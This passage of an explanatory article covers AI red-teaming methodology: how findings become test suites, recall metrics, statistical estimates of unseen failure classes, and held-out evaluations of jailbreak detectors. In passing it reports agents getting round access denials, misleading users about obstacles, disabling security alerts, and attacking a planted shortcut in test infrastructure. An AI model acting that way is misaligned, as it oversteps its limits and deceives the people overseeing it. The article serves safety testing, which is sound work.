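# Recall on Past Red-Team Findings and the Discovery of New Failure Classes in AI Safety Testing

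## How past findings become a test suite, and what recall measures

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make an AI system fail. AI developers do it before they release a model and often afterwards. The red-teamers may be employees, outside specialists in fields such as medicine or computer security, or members of the public competing for prizes. Each failure they record is a finding, which consists of an input and the output the tester judged to be wrong.

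Human red-team campaigns take a lot of time and money, and a developer that releases several models a year can hardly repeat each one in full. Developers therefore turn the findings into an evaluation suite, a fixed set of automated tests with fixed grading rules that they rerun on every version of a model. An obvious way to judge a suite is by its recall on past findings, which is the share of the failures found by human testers that it also catches. High recall is reassuring about those known failures. It is harder to tell what it implies about failures that nobody has recorded, particularly in newer models with new abilities. Researchers have studied this question with statistical arguments and with experiments that hide some failures from the people who build the tests.

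### From a tester's log to a standing test

In 2024, while OpenAI was preparing GPT-4o, a model that could listen and answer in speech, red-teamers found cases where it unintentionally imitated the user's voice. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes what happened to that finding and how the company handles findings in general.

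The tester first records the input and output, or the whole conversation, along with a category, a risk level (such as low, medium or high) and notes on how they chose that level. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes the more detailed form that Microsoft's red team uses, which covers the system under test, the kind of person the tester was playing, the steps taken, the weakness that let the attack work, and the impact. That person can be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a fault by accident, as anyone could have with the voice imitation.

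Next, someone has to decide what kind of failure it is. OpenAI checks whether an existing policy covers the behaviour and whether the output breaks it. If no policy applies, the company writes a new one or changes its account of how the model should behave. The voice finding was obviously linked to fraud and impersonation, but OpenAI could also apply a simpler rule, that the assistant should keep to its preset voice. The finding now belongs to a failure class, a group of findings that share a cause or a kind of harm under a stated taxonomy. The voice case can be grouped with impersonation based on its harm, or with other departures from the preset voice, harmful or not, based on its cause. Microsoft's form has separate entries for weakness and impact, so a team using it could file the same finding either way.

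One recorded input makes a poor test because generative models answer differently from run to run. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a single bad output doesn't show how often that prompt, or prompts like it, will produce another. The testers' prompts therefore become seeds for a larger set. Ahmad and colleagues give the fullest account of this for DALL-E 3, OpenAI's image generator. Testers had found gaps around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. For some of these areas, OpenAI had its language model GPT-4 write more prompts of the same kind, using the testers' prompts as seeds.

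The tests then need a grader, the rule or program that marks each answer as a pass or a fail. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI also used GPT-4 as the grader. A language model processes each user's request before it reaches the image generator, and the grader checked that this model had either refused a disallowed request or rewritten it enough to comply with policy. For GPT-4o, OpenAI built evaluations that detect departures from the preset voice. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' experience, language models are decent graders for simple matters such as hate speech but less reliable in medicine or cybersecurity, where the team turned to human experts.

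How broadly a grader is written strongly affects what the suite can catch later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model it released that September, describes a test built from conversations in which users of earlier models had flagged a factual error. OpenAI scored the new model on whether it made any error and on whether it repeated the flagged one. A suite with only the second score would pass a model that avoided the old error but made a new one.

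Once a finding has become a test, the test runs on each new model. In December 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it measures alignment, meaning how far a model behaves as its developers intend. When the company identifies a failure mode, it often builds a fixed set of tasks or simulated environments with defined criteria, and tracks the results across model generations and deployments. The tests reported for its GPT-6.2 models cover agents that get round explicit denials, mislead users about obstacles, take destructive or unauthorised actions, obey improper requests from other agents, or break the company's published rules for model behaviour. Some of these tests start from the findings of auditor agents, which are AI systems that search another model for misbehaviour. OpenAI validates those findings before it builds a fixed test.

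For example, one test in the Astra card starts each run just after the model has hit a barrier in a work task, such as an access-denied error, and counts any attempt to get round the barrier as a failure. At the highest reasoning setting, the older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in 64% of runs and Astra failed in 19%. Tests also eventually stop being useful. OpenAI dropped two older sets of tests for prompt injection (malicious instructions in material the model reads during a task) because recent models had saturated them.

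Google combines the same methods with more automation. According to its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), developers turn safety policies into static automated tests that guide training. Human red-teamers also probe the models, and in a separate automated process, attacker models try to draw bad answers out of Gemini while judge models score the attempts. The attackers use those scores to improve. They start from written policies, trending topics and past escalations, so old failures seed only part of the search. Developers add the failures they find to both the tests and the training data. Before release, a group outside the development team runs further evaluations and shares only the broad findings, withholding the prompts so that nobody can fit the model to them.

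### Recall per finding and per class

Recall is a term from information retrieval, where it means the share of relevant documents that a search returns. Here the findings take the place of the documents. Suppose a campaign on one model produced N findings, and the suite, run on that same model, flags F of them. Then:

recall per finding = F / N

One reasonable rule is that a suite "flags" a past finding if at least one of its tests makes the model fail in the way the tester recorded. Giving the recorded output directly to the grader is a much easier check because it doesn't try the suite's own inputs. If the suite contains the testers' exact prompts, F will be high almost by construction.

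Recall also depends on how many times each test is run, because some failures appear only intermittently. If a failure appears in 20% of runs, a single rerun misses it 80% of the time, while ten reruns catch it at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A recall figure therefore means little without the number of attempts. Bullwinkel and colleagues sent each prompt 50 times when they tested an image generator for gender bias.

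The alternative is to work out recall within each failure class and then average. With K classes, where class 1 has N₁ findings of which the suite flags F₁, and so on:

recall per class = (F₁/N₁ + F₂/N₂ + … + F_K/N_K) / K

The two can disagree badly. In this invented example, two suites face the same 100 findings.

| Failure class | Findings | Flagged by suite A | Flagged by suite B |
|---|---|---|---|
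| Harmful advice | 80 | 78 | 40 |
| Leaks of private data | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| False reports of finished work | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Voice imitation | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| **Recall per finding** | | 86% | 55% |
| **Recall per class** | | 44% | 70% |

Suite A looks far better when recall is measured per finding, but it misses two classes entirely. It scores higher because the testers logged a great deal of harmful advice, which may reflect their instructions as much as what users encounter. Ahmad and colleagues explain that internal teams at OpenAI generally make the first decisions about which areas a campaign should cover. Per-class recall corrects for the uneven number of findings in each class, but it depends on how the classes are defined. Merging the last two rows into a single class would raise suite A's per-class recall from 44% to 59% without changing any test.

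Neither version of recall penalises false alarms, so a suite that failed every answer would have perfect recall. This is a concern in practice. When Google manually reviewed the flagged content behind its automated safety scores, it found that the apparent losses were overwhelmingly either false positives or not egregious.

Recall is also easy to confuse with the pass rates that developers publish. A pass rate is the share of attempts on which the model behaves acceptably, whereas recall measures how well the tests catch past findings. A suite that catches nothing has zero recall, yet every model gets a perfect pass rate on it.

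### Why the model has to be the same

Recall is meaningful only when measured on the model in which the testers found the failures, with the same safeguards and tools. Once developers fix those failures, the old prompts get safe answers and the suite has nothing left to flag. On a fully repaired model, F therefore falls to zero whether the suite is excellent or useless.

Ahmad and colleagues describe red-teaming campaigns on early snapshots with no safety measures, on snapshots with some, and on finished products. A finding from an unprotected snapshot may be obsolete by release. The developer therefore has to record which version each finding came from and keep that version working for as long as it wants to measure recall on it.

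If the next model passes every test in the suite, the result alone doesn't show why. The fix may have addressed the underlying cause, or only the recorded prompts and close variants of them. The test may also be out of date. OpenAI notes that an environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it, a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

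There is also a selection effect. For Astra, OpenAI assembled a fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety training) from attacker models instructed to break earlier GPT models. The two older models in the comparison refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected because the prompts were designed to beat earlier models. If two models each fail on 10% of all prompts, independently, and the test uses only the prompts that the first model failed, the first will score 0% and the second 90%, even though they are equally safe. Real models share many weaknesses, so the true gap will be smaller, but the bias still favours whichever model the testers did not attack.

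### Four degrees of novelty

People use "new failure" for anything from a rephrased question to a kind of harm that no earlier system could have caused, so it helps to distinguish four degrees of novelty.

The smallest departure from a past finding is new wording, where someone makes the same request in other words or another language. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Phi-3.5, a family of Microsoft language models, in four languages. Microsoft had done the later stages of training, including safety training, only in English, yet refusals carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. A test suite with many variants has a fair chance of covering failures of this kind.

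A new technique for eliciting a known harm is a bigger departure from past findings. The same team tested a model that accepts both text and pictures. It usually refused text requests for illegal content, but often complied when the request came through the image input. The harm was already known, but the model would have scored well on a suite that tested only text requests.

A more distant case is a new kind of harm or misbehaviour, which models could already produce but nobody had listed as a failure. Microsoft's testers, for example, have looked at how chatbots respond to users in distress, such as someone who has lost a loved one. Chatbots could already hold these conversations, but nobody can write a grader for them without an agreed standard for a bad reply. In 2025 the team was still drawing up guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine.

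The last degree is a failure that a new capability makes possible, such as GPT-4o's voice imitation. A model that only writes text cannot copy anyone's voice, so no campaign on such a model could have logged the problem. Reasonable decisions to skip tests can leave more gaps in the log. Bullwinkel and colleagues call a model "capability constrained" when it is too weak to fall for some attack, for instance because it cannot read the encoding the attack relies on, and they think testing it for that attack is probably a waste of resources. That seems right for the weak model, but it also means the log has no finding of that type when a stronger model arrives.

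New wording and new techniques usually stay inside an existing failure class. The other two degrees can produce a novel failure class, one that was not in the taxonomy when the suite's builders froze it. A developer whose taxonomy has broad headings will rarely report a novel class. OpenAI has disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover monitoring notifications and disabled security alerts. Under a heading as broad as "improper actions", that is another instance of a known class, even if no test in the suite resembles it.

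### The dispute over what recall is worth

Recall matters first because of regressions, which are failures that return after a developer has dealt with them. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the safety document for the GPT-6.2 models of November 2026, quotes OpenAI as saying that it saw regressions in jailbreak resistance and adjusted the models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Detecting a regression requires an earlier measurement for comparison. Fixed tests provide one with little effort, and high recall is a reason to think that they would detect a known problem if it returned. Low recall is even more informative, because there is little reason to trust a suite that misses failures its builders already knew about.

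Fixed tests also let developers rank models. Bullwinkel and colleagues, who maintain that red-teaming and benchmarking are different activities, acknowledge that benchmarks make it easy to compare several models on common data. Some evidence suggests that the rankings carry over to real use. OpenAI studied how models respond to warnings in tests and in production, and found that models with better test scores tended to do better in production. The test rates were less reliable as estimates of real behaviour. To the company's surprise, models that often reason about how they will be graded respected warnings more in production than in comparable test cases.

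The objection is that recall is measured only against failures somebody has already noticed. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that safety benchmarks "measure preexisting notions of harm" and that people therefore cannot rely on them when a system gains abilities whose harms are not yet understood. OpenAI concedes much of this about its own tests. After its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, it built a test that plants a tempting shortcut in the infrastructure surrounding very hard hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at the highest reasoning setting, and Astra did so in none. OpenAI adds that Astra's result does not establish that it would respect every boundary in the real world, since the test covers two planted services in one unusual kind of task.

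Refreshing the tests helps with this, but Google, which updates its adversarial datasets as risks change, says the updates make strict comparison between model families difficult. Leaving the tests unchanged also has a drawback. thezvi expects evaluations to become more misleading over time while the challenge grows, so he reads similar scores from one model to the next as a sign of falling behind. He offers no measurement to support this judgement, but it shows how people can disagree about whether a steady score is good news.

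Both camps can accept that recall measures something real, but they disagree about how closely unrecorded failures resemble recorded ones. If the next failure comes from the same population as the old findings, and the testers sampled that population fairly, then recall on the sample should give some evidence about recall on the rest. A new capability adds failures to that population, and the old sample includes none of them.

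## What statistics can say about failures nobody has seen

Suppose a red team attacks one model until it has recorded 400 successful attacks, and analysts sort these into 30 failure classes. Twelve classes contain one attack each. The developer then builds a suite that flags 380 of the 400 attacks, a recall per finding of 95%.

The chance that the team's next successful attack will belong to a 31st class is a different quantity, called the missing mass. The usual estimator, Good–Turing, divides the number of classes seen exactly once by the total number of observations. In this example it gives 12/400, or 3%.

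The calculation doesn't use the suite's results. A suite that flagged only 200 of the 400 attacks would have 50% recall, but the estimated missing mass would still be 3%. The estimate can also change without affecting recall. If every class found had appeared at least twice, the estimate would be zero, and a suite that flagged 380 of the attacks would still have 95% recall.

A suite can have a high overall score while missing every new class of failure. If the same team kept attacking the same model, about 97% of its successful attacks would fall into known classes. Assuming the suite's recall on those stayed at 95%, it would flag about 92% of all future successes if it missed every new class, and about 95% if it caught them all.

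### Why rare classes predict unseen ones

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good devised the estimator while breaking German naval ciphers in the Second World War. *When To Stop Fuzzing*, a chapter of the online software-testing textbook *The Fuzzing Book*, recreates a simplified version of their problem, in which each message has a three-letter key and some keys are far more common than others. After 2,000 simulated messages, 802 keys had appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance that the next message would use an unseen key was 802/2,000, or 40.1%. Of the next 1,000 messages, 41.2% used an unseen key.

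If we set aside one of the 400 attacks at random, the chance that its class doesn't appear among the other 399 is 12/400, because 12 of the attacks are the only ones in their class. If the order of the attacks carries no information, we can treat the attack we set aside as the next one to arrive, which is why this method works.

Let p be the probability that a successful attack belongs to a particular class. The chance that the class is absent from the first n attacks and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n + 1 attacks is (n + 1)p(1 − p)ⁿ, because it could appear in any of the n + 1 positions. Dividing the second expression by n + 1 gives the first. Summing over all classes shows that the expected share of n + 1 attacks whose class appears only once equals the expected missing mass after n attacks. *Forking* (2026), a paper on overfitting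 in machine learning, gives the same identity.

The identity is exact on average, but a single campaign can land well away from the average. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a guarantee that McAllester and Ortiz published in 2003. With N observations and a permitted error probability γ, the estimate lies within this distance of the true missing mass:

1/N + 2.42 √(ln(4/γ)/N)

For 400 attacks and γ = 5%, the distance is about 26 percentage points, so the guarantee allows a true missing mass anywhere from zero to 29%. Reducing the distance to one percentage point would take more than 250,000 successful attacks. The formula has to hold for every possible population, and the error in a given campaign is usually much smaller, but few red teams will ever have enough data to guarantee a figure as precise as 3%.

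The estimate is less reliable for very small samples. Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar (2026), in *Rarity of Singletons Matters*, give an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers fell into six groups by meaning, three of which had a single member, so the estimate was 3/15, or 20%. This was close to the true value they had set, 21%, but one more or one fewer single-member group would have shifted the estimate by almost seven percentage points. Their remedy moves the estimate towards 50% when single-member groups dominate the sample.

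Developers may also look at the results while a campaign is running and stop once the estimate seems low enough, which favours estimates that are low by luck. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) addresses this with an "anytime-valid" estimator, whose guarantee holds whenever the tester stops. Earlier work on AI evaluation applied Good–Turing to samples whose size was fixed in advance.

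### From species to software defects

Ecologists use the same estimator to judge how likely the next insect they trap is to be a new species. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applies it to fuzzing, which means running software on many automatically generated inputs to try to make it crash. Each input corresponds to an insect, and inputs that take the same path through the code with the same outcome count as one species.

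Böhme ran a fuzzer for a week on a program that decodes JPEG images. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths had each been taken by only one input, so the estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, with 124.8 million inputs and 95 such paths, the estimate had dropped to about 8 in 10 million. The program had not crashed. Any input that crashed it would have counted as taking a new path, so the estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash, whereas testers could previously say only that they had found nothing so far.

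Böhme limits the claim to one fuzzer and one program. The estimate leaves out defects that are triggered only by inputs the fuzzer cannot generate, and errors that the detection tool doesn't recognise. In the red-team example, the 3% likewise applies only to what the same testers would find next with the same methods and graders.

A developer about to release a product wants to know how likely a user is to encounter a defect that testing missed. In *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect*, Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) treat each beta-test report as a random draw from the user population and estimate this probability as the fraction of reports that concern a defect reported only once. They derive this by assuming that all such reports come from an unlimited supply of defects, each too rare to appear twice. Some of the reports actually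 concern ordinary defects that happened to come up once, so the estimate is too high on average, which is the safer direction for a release decision.

The estimate is a ceiling only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the mean estimate was 29.3% and the mean true value was 27.7%, but the estimate fell below the true value in 47% of samples. A developer who wants a ceiling that holds in nearly every sample has to add a margin for sampling error, as Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas suggest.

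They also insist on data that record how many users encountered each defect. Public bug archives don't record this, because most defects are filed once no matter how many people encounter them. The same problem can arise in a red-team log. If analysts keep only one example of each class from the 400 attacks, the log has 30 entries in 30 classes, and the estimate rises from 3% to 100%.

### Two teams and the number of missing classes

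A missing mass of 3% doesn't show how many classes remain. It could be one class that accounts for 3% of successful attacks, or 300 that account for 0.01% each. Biologists estimate the size of animal populations by capture–recapture, which *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) proposed using for software vulnerabilities. For example, a biologist catches 41 frogs in a pond, marks them and lets them go. A week later, she catches 62 frogs and finds that six have marks. Marked frogs therefore make up about 6/62 of the frogs in the pond, so there are about 41 × 62 / 6, or 424, frogs in total. A correction for small samples lowers this to 377.

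Two red teams can do the same with failure classes. Suppose team A finds 30 classes and team B, working separately on the same model, finds 24, of which 18 are also on A's list. B has found 18 of A's 30, or 60%. If B finds 60% of all classes, whether or not A found them, then its 24 classes are 60% of the total, and the total is 40:

estimated total = (30 × 24) / 18 = 40

Between them the teams have found 30 + 24 − 18 = 36 classes, so about four remain unseen.

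Now suppose B read A's report before starting and repeated some of its attacks, raising the overlap to 22. The estimated total falls to 30 × 24 / 22, or about 33. The teams have found 32 classes between them, so only about one seems to be missing. The model is the same and the teams have found fewer classes, but the estimate looks more reassuring because B's work was no longer independent of A's.

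An evaluation suite built from A's findings is an extreme case of this. Suppose someone treats the suite as the second team, and it flags 28 of A's 30 classes and nothing else. The overlap is 28, so the estimated total is 30 × 28 / 28 = 30, which leaves no unseen classes. If the suite flagged only three of A's classes, the estimate would still be 30 × 3 / 3 = 30. A suite that can flag only what A found will always produce an estimate of zero unseen classes, whatever its recall.

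The estimate can also be too low when the teams work independently, because some classes are much easier to find than others. For example, a model might have 18 easy classes, all of which both teams find, and 120 hard ones, of which A finds 12 and B finds 6 at random. There is about a 52% chance that the teams have no hard classes in common. In that case, A has 30 classes, B has 24 and they share 18, as before. The formula again gives four unseen classes, but the true number is 102.

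Geer reports that Vander Wiel and Votta's 1993 study of software design reviews advised grouping faults of similar difficulty and making a separate estimate for each group. This works only if every group includes some faults that more than one reviewer found. In the example above, the hard classes have no overlap, so the formula would divide by zero. Geer suggests starting with three or more independent penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) against the same target. In 2015 he knew of nobody who had tried these methods on undiscovered security vulnerabilities.

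### What a run with no failures can prove

Many test runs find no failures. If a model fails at rate p, the chance that N independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting that to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% confidence ceiling on the failure rate of roughly 3/N. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that no failures in 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark, gives a ceiling of 0.57%, or about one in 174.

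The 3/N ceiling on the failure rate p assumes that the grader recognises every failure. If it recognises only a share d of them, failures show up at rate p × d, and the ceiling rises to 3/(N × d). For 1,000 clean tests, the ceiling is 0.3% with a perfect grader and 0.5% with one that recognises 60% of failures. We can measure d by giving the grader past bad outputs, but only for known classes of failure. For a new class, d might be close to zero, and the ceiling would then be so high that the clean run would prove nothing about that class.

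Rare failures are hard to catch even with a perfect grader. Suppose one conversation in ten million goes badly wrong and a developer samples a million. The chance of seeing at least one failure is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 9.5%. Raising it to 95% would take about 30 million samples. A service that handles 100 million conversations a day would produce about ten such failures daily. A failure may also appear in a large sample and go unnoticed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) therefore bases its detection threshold on the assumption that its audit finds every new type of failure that occurs at least ten times.

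Kaur mainly asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. She compares two hypotheses, that a model fails at some worrying rate and that it fails at half that rate, and calculates how much more likely the result is under one than the other. The table uses her figures for a 520-prompt test to show what someone should believe after a clean result if they started out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely.

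| Worrying failure rate | Belief in that rate after no failures | Belief in that rate after one failure | Clean prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 13% | 458 |
| 0.1% | 44% | 61% | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 49% | 66% | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 50% | 67% | 460,514 |

A clean run is strong evidence against a failure rate of 1%. Even a run with one failure is mildly reassuring, because a model with that rate would be expected to fail about five times. But a clean run barely changes the odds of a 0.01% failure rate. Kaur concludes that benchmarks are useful but cannot rule out rare failures. With 100,000 independent prompts, a clean run can halve the odds of a worrying failure rate only if that rate is above about 1.4 in 100,000. Rescoring the same outputs adds no evidence, but changing the grader so that it detects more failures can help, since it changes what the test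 counts.

The prompts also have to be independent, which is a problem for suites that developers build from old findings. Kaur uses a standard correction for clustered data, in which the effective sample size is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of prompts in each cluster and ρ measures how similar the results are within a cluster. If a developer writes 25 variants of each of the 400 attacks and ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 prompts carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones.

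Finding no failures on one kind of prompt also puts no upper bound on failures with another kind. Kaur compared two benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. On a text-similarity scale, the benchmark prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and about 0.06 against the real queries. The real queries were mostly ordinary use, so the comparison doesn't show how well the benchmarks match real attacks.

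Skilled human attackers can provide much more evidence per attempt, but Kaur counts an entire campaign as one trial because an expert chooses each attack in light of the last. The strength of the evidence depends on how much the campaign's chance of success differs between unsafe and acceptable models. In one of her invented examples, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the odds as much when the worrying rate is 0.1%. If the campaign succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, its failure would lower the odds by only a third. To measure the success rate against unsafe models, a developer has to run the campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Kaur finds that developers often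 build such models but almost never report the rate.

### Attackers do not sample at random

Good–Turing treats successful attacks as independent draws from a fixed population, but red-teamers learn as they go. A tester who finds a weakness tends to return to it, which adds attacks to known classes. If the testers in the example repeat each of the 12 one-off attacks to confirm it and log the repeats as new successes, the log grows to 412 attacks with no one-off classes. The estimate then drops from 3% to zero, even though the testers have learned nothing about what remains unseen. A prize scheme that pays only for new kinds of failure pushes the estimate up, since participants have little reason to report repeats.

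Fuzzers that learn from earlier inputs have a similar problem. Böhme's 2018 experiments suggested that the resulting bias shrinks as a campaign goes on. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for non-learning fuzzers substantially underestimate the risk when the fuzzer adapts. An engineer who relies on these estimators might stop a campaign that needs to run orders of magnitude longer. The paper also develops estimators for adaptive fuzzers, but they are for programs with known search rules, which human red-teamers don't have.

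The estimate can also be too high when several classes appear together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) describes an imaginary program in which the 100th test enters a rarely visited part of the code and reaches about a thousand new elements. The number of elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and dividing by 100 gives an impossible "probability" of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the tests that contain at least one such element, which gives 3/100. The same fix suits red-team logs in which one long conversation contains several kinds of failure.

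### Classes depend on how finely one sorts

The 3% also depends on how the analysts divided the 400 attacks into 30 classes. If they had merged the 12 one-off classes into larger neighbouring ones, no class would have exactly one member and the estimate would be zero. Treating every distinct wording as its own class would make all 400 attacks one-offs and raise the estimate to 100%.

Each figure can be fair for the way its failures were sorted. New wordings turn up all the time, while entirely new kinds of harm may be very rare, so a missing-mass estimate means little unless the developer publishes the sorting rules with it. The rules also need to be set before anyone sees the estimate, because someone who wanted a low figure could merge classes until they got one. Capture–recapture is just as sensitive to the sorting rules. If the analysts use ten broad headings and both teams find something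 under each, the overlap is complete and the estimated number of unseen classes is zero.

Even with fixed rules, people disagree about individual cases. Böhme cites a study in which taxonomic experts were right only 60% of the time when asked whether two pictures showed the same species of bumblebee. Failure classes are less clearly defined than bumblebee species, and moving a few attacks between classes could noticeably change a count of 12.

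### A new model changes the population

All these methods estimate what remains unseen in the population that the testers sampled, and repairs alone can change that population. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas compare a software defect to a closed door, since a user stopped by one defect never reaches any others behind it. The hidden defects cannot affect more users than the defect blocking them does, so the researchers conclude that their estimate covers hidden defects automatically. This works while the blocking defect is undiscovered, because the estimate already allows for the users it would stop. The estimate doesn't allow for users stopped by a known defect, and once developers repair that defect, those users can reach any defects behind it. If the repaired defect had stopped 20% of users, up to 20% could now meet a new one. The researchers claim only that each estimate is valid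 for the software as it stood at the time, and they make no claim about how one estimate relates to the next.

New abilities can change the population far more. For example, Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the greater persuasive power of newer language models led Microsoft's red team to consider how someone could weaponize them. The older model's log cannot contain such failures even once, as with GPT-4o's voice imitation.

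A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a share w of successful attacks on the new model depends on a new ability, and the rest resemble the old ones. None of the 30 classes covers the new attacks, so the missing mass becomes:

(1 − w) × 3% + w

If w is 10%, the missing mass rises from 3% to 12.7%, but the suite's recall on the old model is still 95%. The 400 old attacks contain no information about w, so the developer can estimate it only from failures of the new model.

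## Experiments that hold back attack types, time periods or models

In a held-out test, a developer sets aside some known failures to stand in for undiscovered ones, which it cannot measure. It builds the test suite from the remaining findings and checks how many of the held-out failures the suite flags. The test's value depends on how much the held-out failures differ from the rest.

Most published experiments of this kind test detectors, also called guard models, which screen the inputs to an AI system and flag attacks. A detector's job is in one respect easier than an evaluation suite's, because the experimenter supplies the new attack, whereas a suite must already contain an input that provokes the failure and a grader that recognises it. If detectors do badly on new attacks, suites built from the same old findings probably will too, but good detector results are weaker evidence about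 how suites will do.

### Old and new attacks in the 1998 DARPA evaluation

Computer security researchers were already scoring old and new attacks separately in 1998. That year MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested software for detecting network break-ins. *Evaluating Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Lippmann, Fried and colleagues, describes a test network that imitated a small Air Force base, with simulated secretaries, programmers and managers sending mail and browsing the web. Six research groups tuned their systems on seven weeks of traffic with the attacks labelled, then ran them on two weeks of unlabelled traffic. The unlabelled traffic contained 120 attacks, some of types that had not appeared in the first seven weeks.

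For each of four categories of attack, Lippmann and colleagues averaged the detection rates of the two best systems at ten false alarms a day. The averages ranged from 63% to 93% on old attack types. On new types, they were below 25% for attacks that disrupt a service and for attacks that let an outsider into a machine. The systems detected new types of scans for weak points, and new types of attacks that give an ordinary user full control of a machine, about as well as old ones.

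The new attacks in those last two categories mostly resembled old ones. The new scans used the same network protocols as the old scans and also touched many addresses in a short time. The new attacks for gaining full control exploited different software weaknesses, but many of them left similar traces. The systems usually failed to detect new attacks that used a different mechanism or network service. Fifteen attack types appeared only in the test, including four that Lincoln Laboratory had invented for it. The three best general-purpose systems missed all four, along with five of the other 11.

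The samples were small. Lippmann and colleagues put the uncertainty on a system's detection rate within a category at 12 to 18 percentage points, and it must be larger for old and new attacks measured separately. Even so, the gaps of nearly 40 points or more in two categories are unlikely to be due to chance.

A single overall score would have hidden most of this. The best system detected about 75% of all the test attacks with fewer than two false alarms a day, because it caught nearly all the old ones. Another system learned what normal activity looks like instead of using rules for known attacks. It caught all 22 attempts to gain full control of one kind of machine, with slightly more than ten false alarms a day. In *Analysis and Results of the 1999 DARPA Off-Line Intrusion Detection Evaluation*, Lippmann, Haines and colleagues describe a second round with eight participating sites and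 58 attack types, in which accuracy on previously unseen attacks was again poor.

### Five ways to split the findings

The DARPA team split its attacks by type. A developer can split a log of red-team findings in other ways, which the table orders by how much novelty the held-out part can contain.

| How the developer splits the findings | What can be new in the hidden part | What a good score shows | How information leaks |
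|---|---|---|---|
| At random | Wording | The suite copes with rephrasing | Paraphrases and shared templates fall on both sides |
| By attack family | Technique | Lessons from other techniques carry over to this one | Close relatives have separate family names |
| By date | Whatever arrived after the cut-off | The old findings stayed useful for that long | Old attacks keep circulating, and analysts sort early findings with later knowledge |
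| By the team that found them | Methods, interests and writing style | The suite doesn't depend on one team's habits | Teams share instructions and public sources |
| By model generation | The model's weaknesses and abilities | Old tests still work on a newer model | The models share training data, and the same list of harms guides both campaigns |

The order is only a rough guide. A quiet year can bring less novelty than one unusual attack family.

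### Random splits and what they miss

Suppose the developer who wrote 25 variants of each of 400 attacks holds back a random fifth of the 10,000 prompts. For each prompt held back, an average of about 19 other variants of the same attack will remain. A high score then shows little more than that the suite works on new wording. The developer can prevent this leakage by keeping all the variants of an attack on the same side of the split.

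Shared templates are harder to spot. Many jailbreaks combine a harmful request with reusable text meant to get it past the model's safeguards. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, describes a published set of attacks in which every prompt made the same underlying request and only the added text varied much. A detector could do well on that set just by recognising the request. The researchers therefore built a version with 850 different requests. They also removed duplicates and any overlap between the prompts used to calibrate the detectors and those used to score them.

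Leakage can also come from a model's training data. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026), which presents a guard model, reports recall of 80.6% on a public set of attacks. Recall was 99.6% on one contaminated category, and overall recall dropped to 78.4% when that category was removed. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, since the attacks in that category could have been easy to detect anyway.

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much a stricter split changes the result. Fomin, of the security company Zenity, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets of attacks and ordinary requests. Simple classifiers had to distinguish attacks from ordinary requests using a language model's internal activity as it processed each prompt. The score was the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher danger rating than a randomly chosen harmless prompt.

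With a random split, the classifier for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996. Fomin then left out one whole dataset at a time, trained on the others and tested on the missing one, and the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four language models, the gap between the two kinds of split ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

The most likely explanation is that each dataset has a recognisable style. A separate classifier could identify the dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time, and many of the datasets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising one of these datasets was enough to classify the prompt. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, because a gap of 12.5 points remained on five datasets that contained both kinds of prompt, and removing 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 points. Fomin doesn't claim that those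 features cause the gap, and none of seven standard remedies closed it.

*Gate AI* (2026), a security vendor's evaluation of its own product, takes its headline figures from an ordinary random split. It uses a stricter split, which keeps related samples together, only to check for leakage.

### Leaving out a family of attacks

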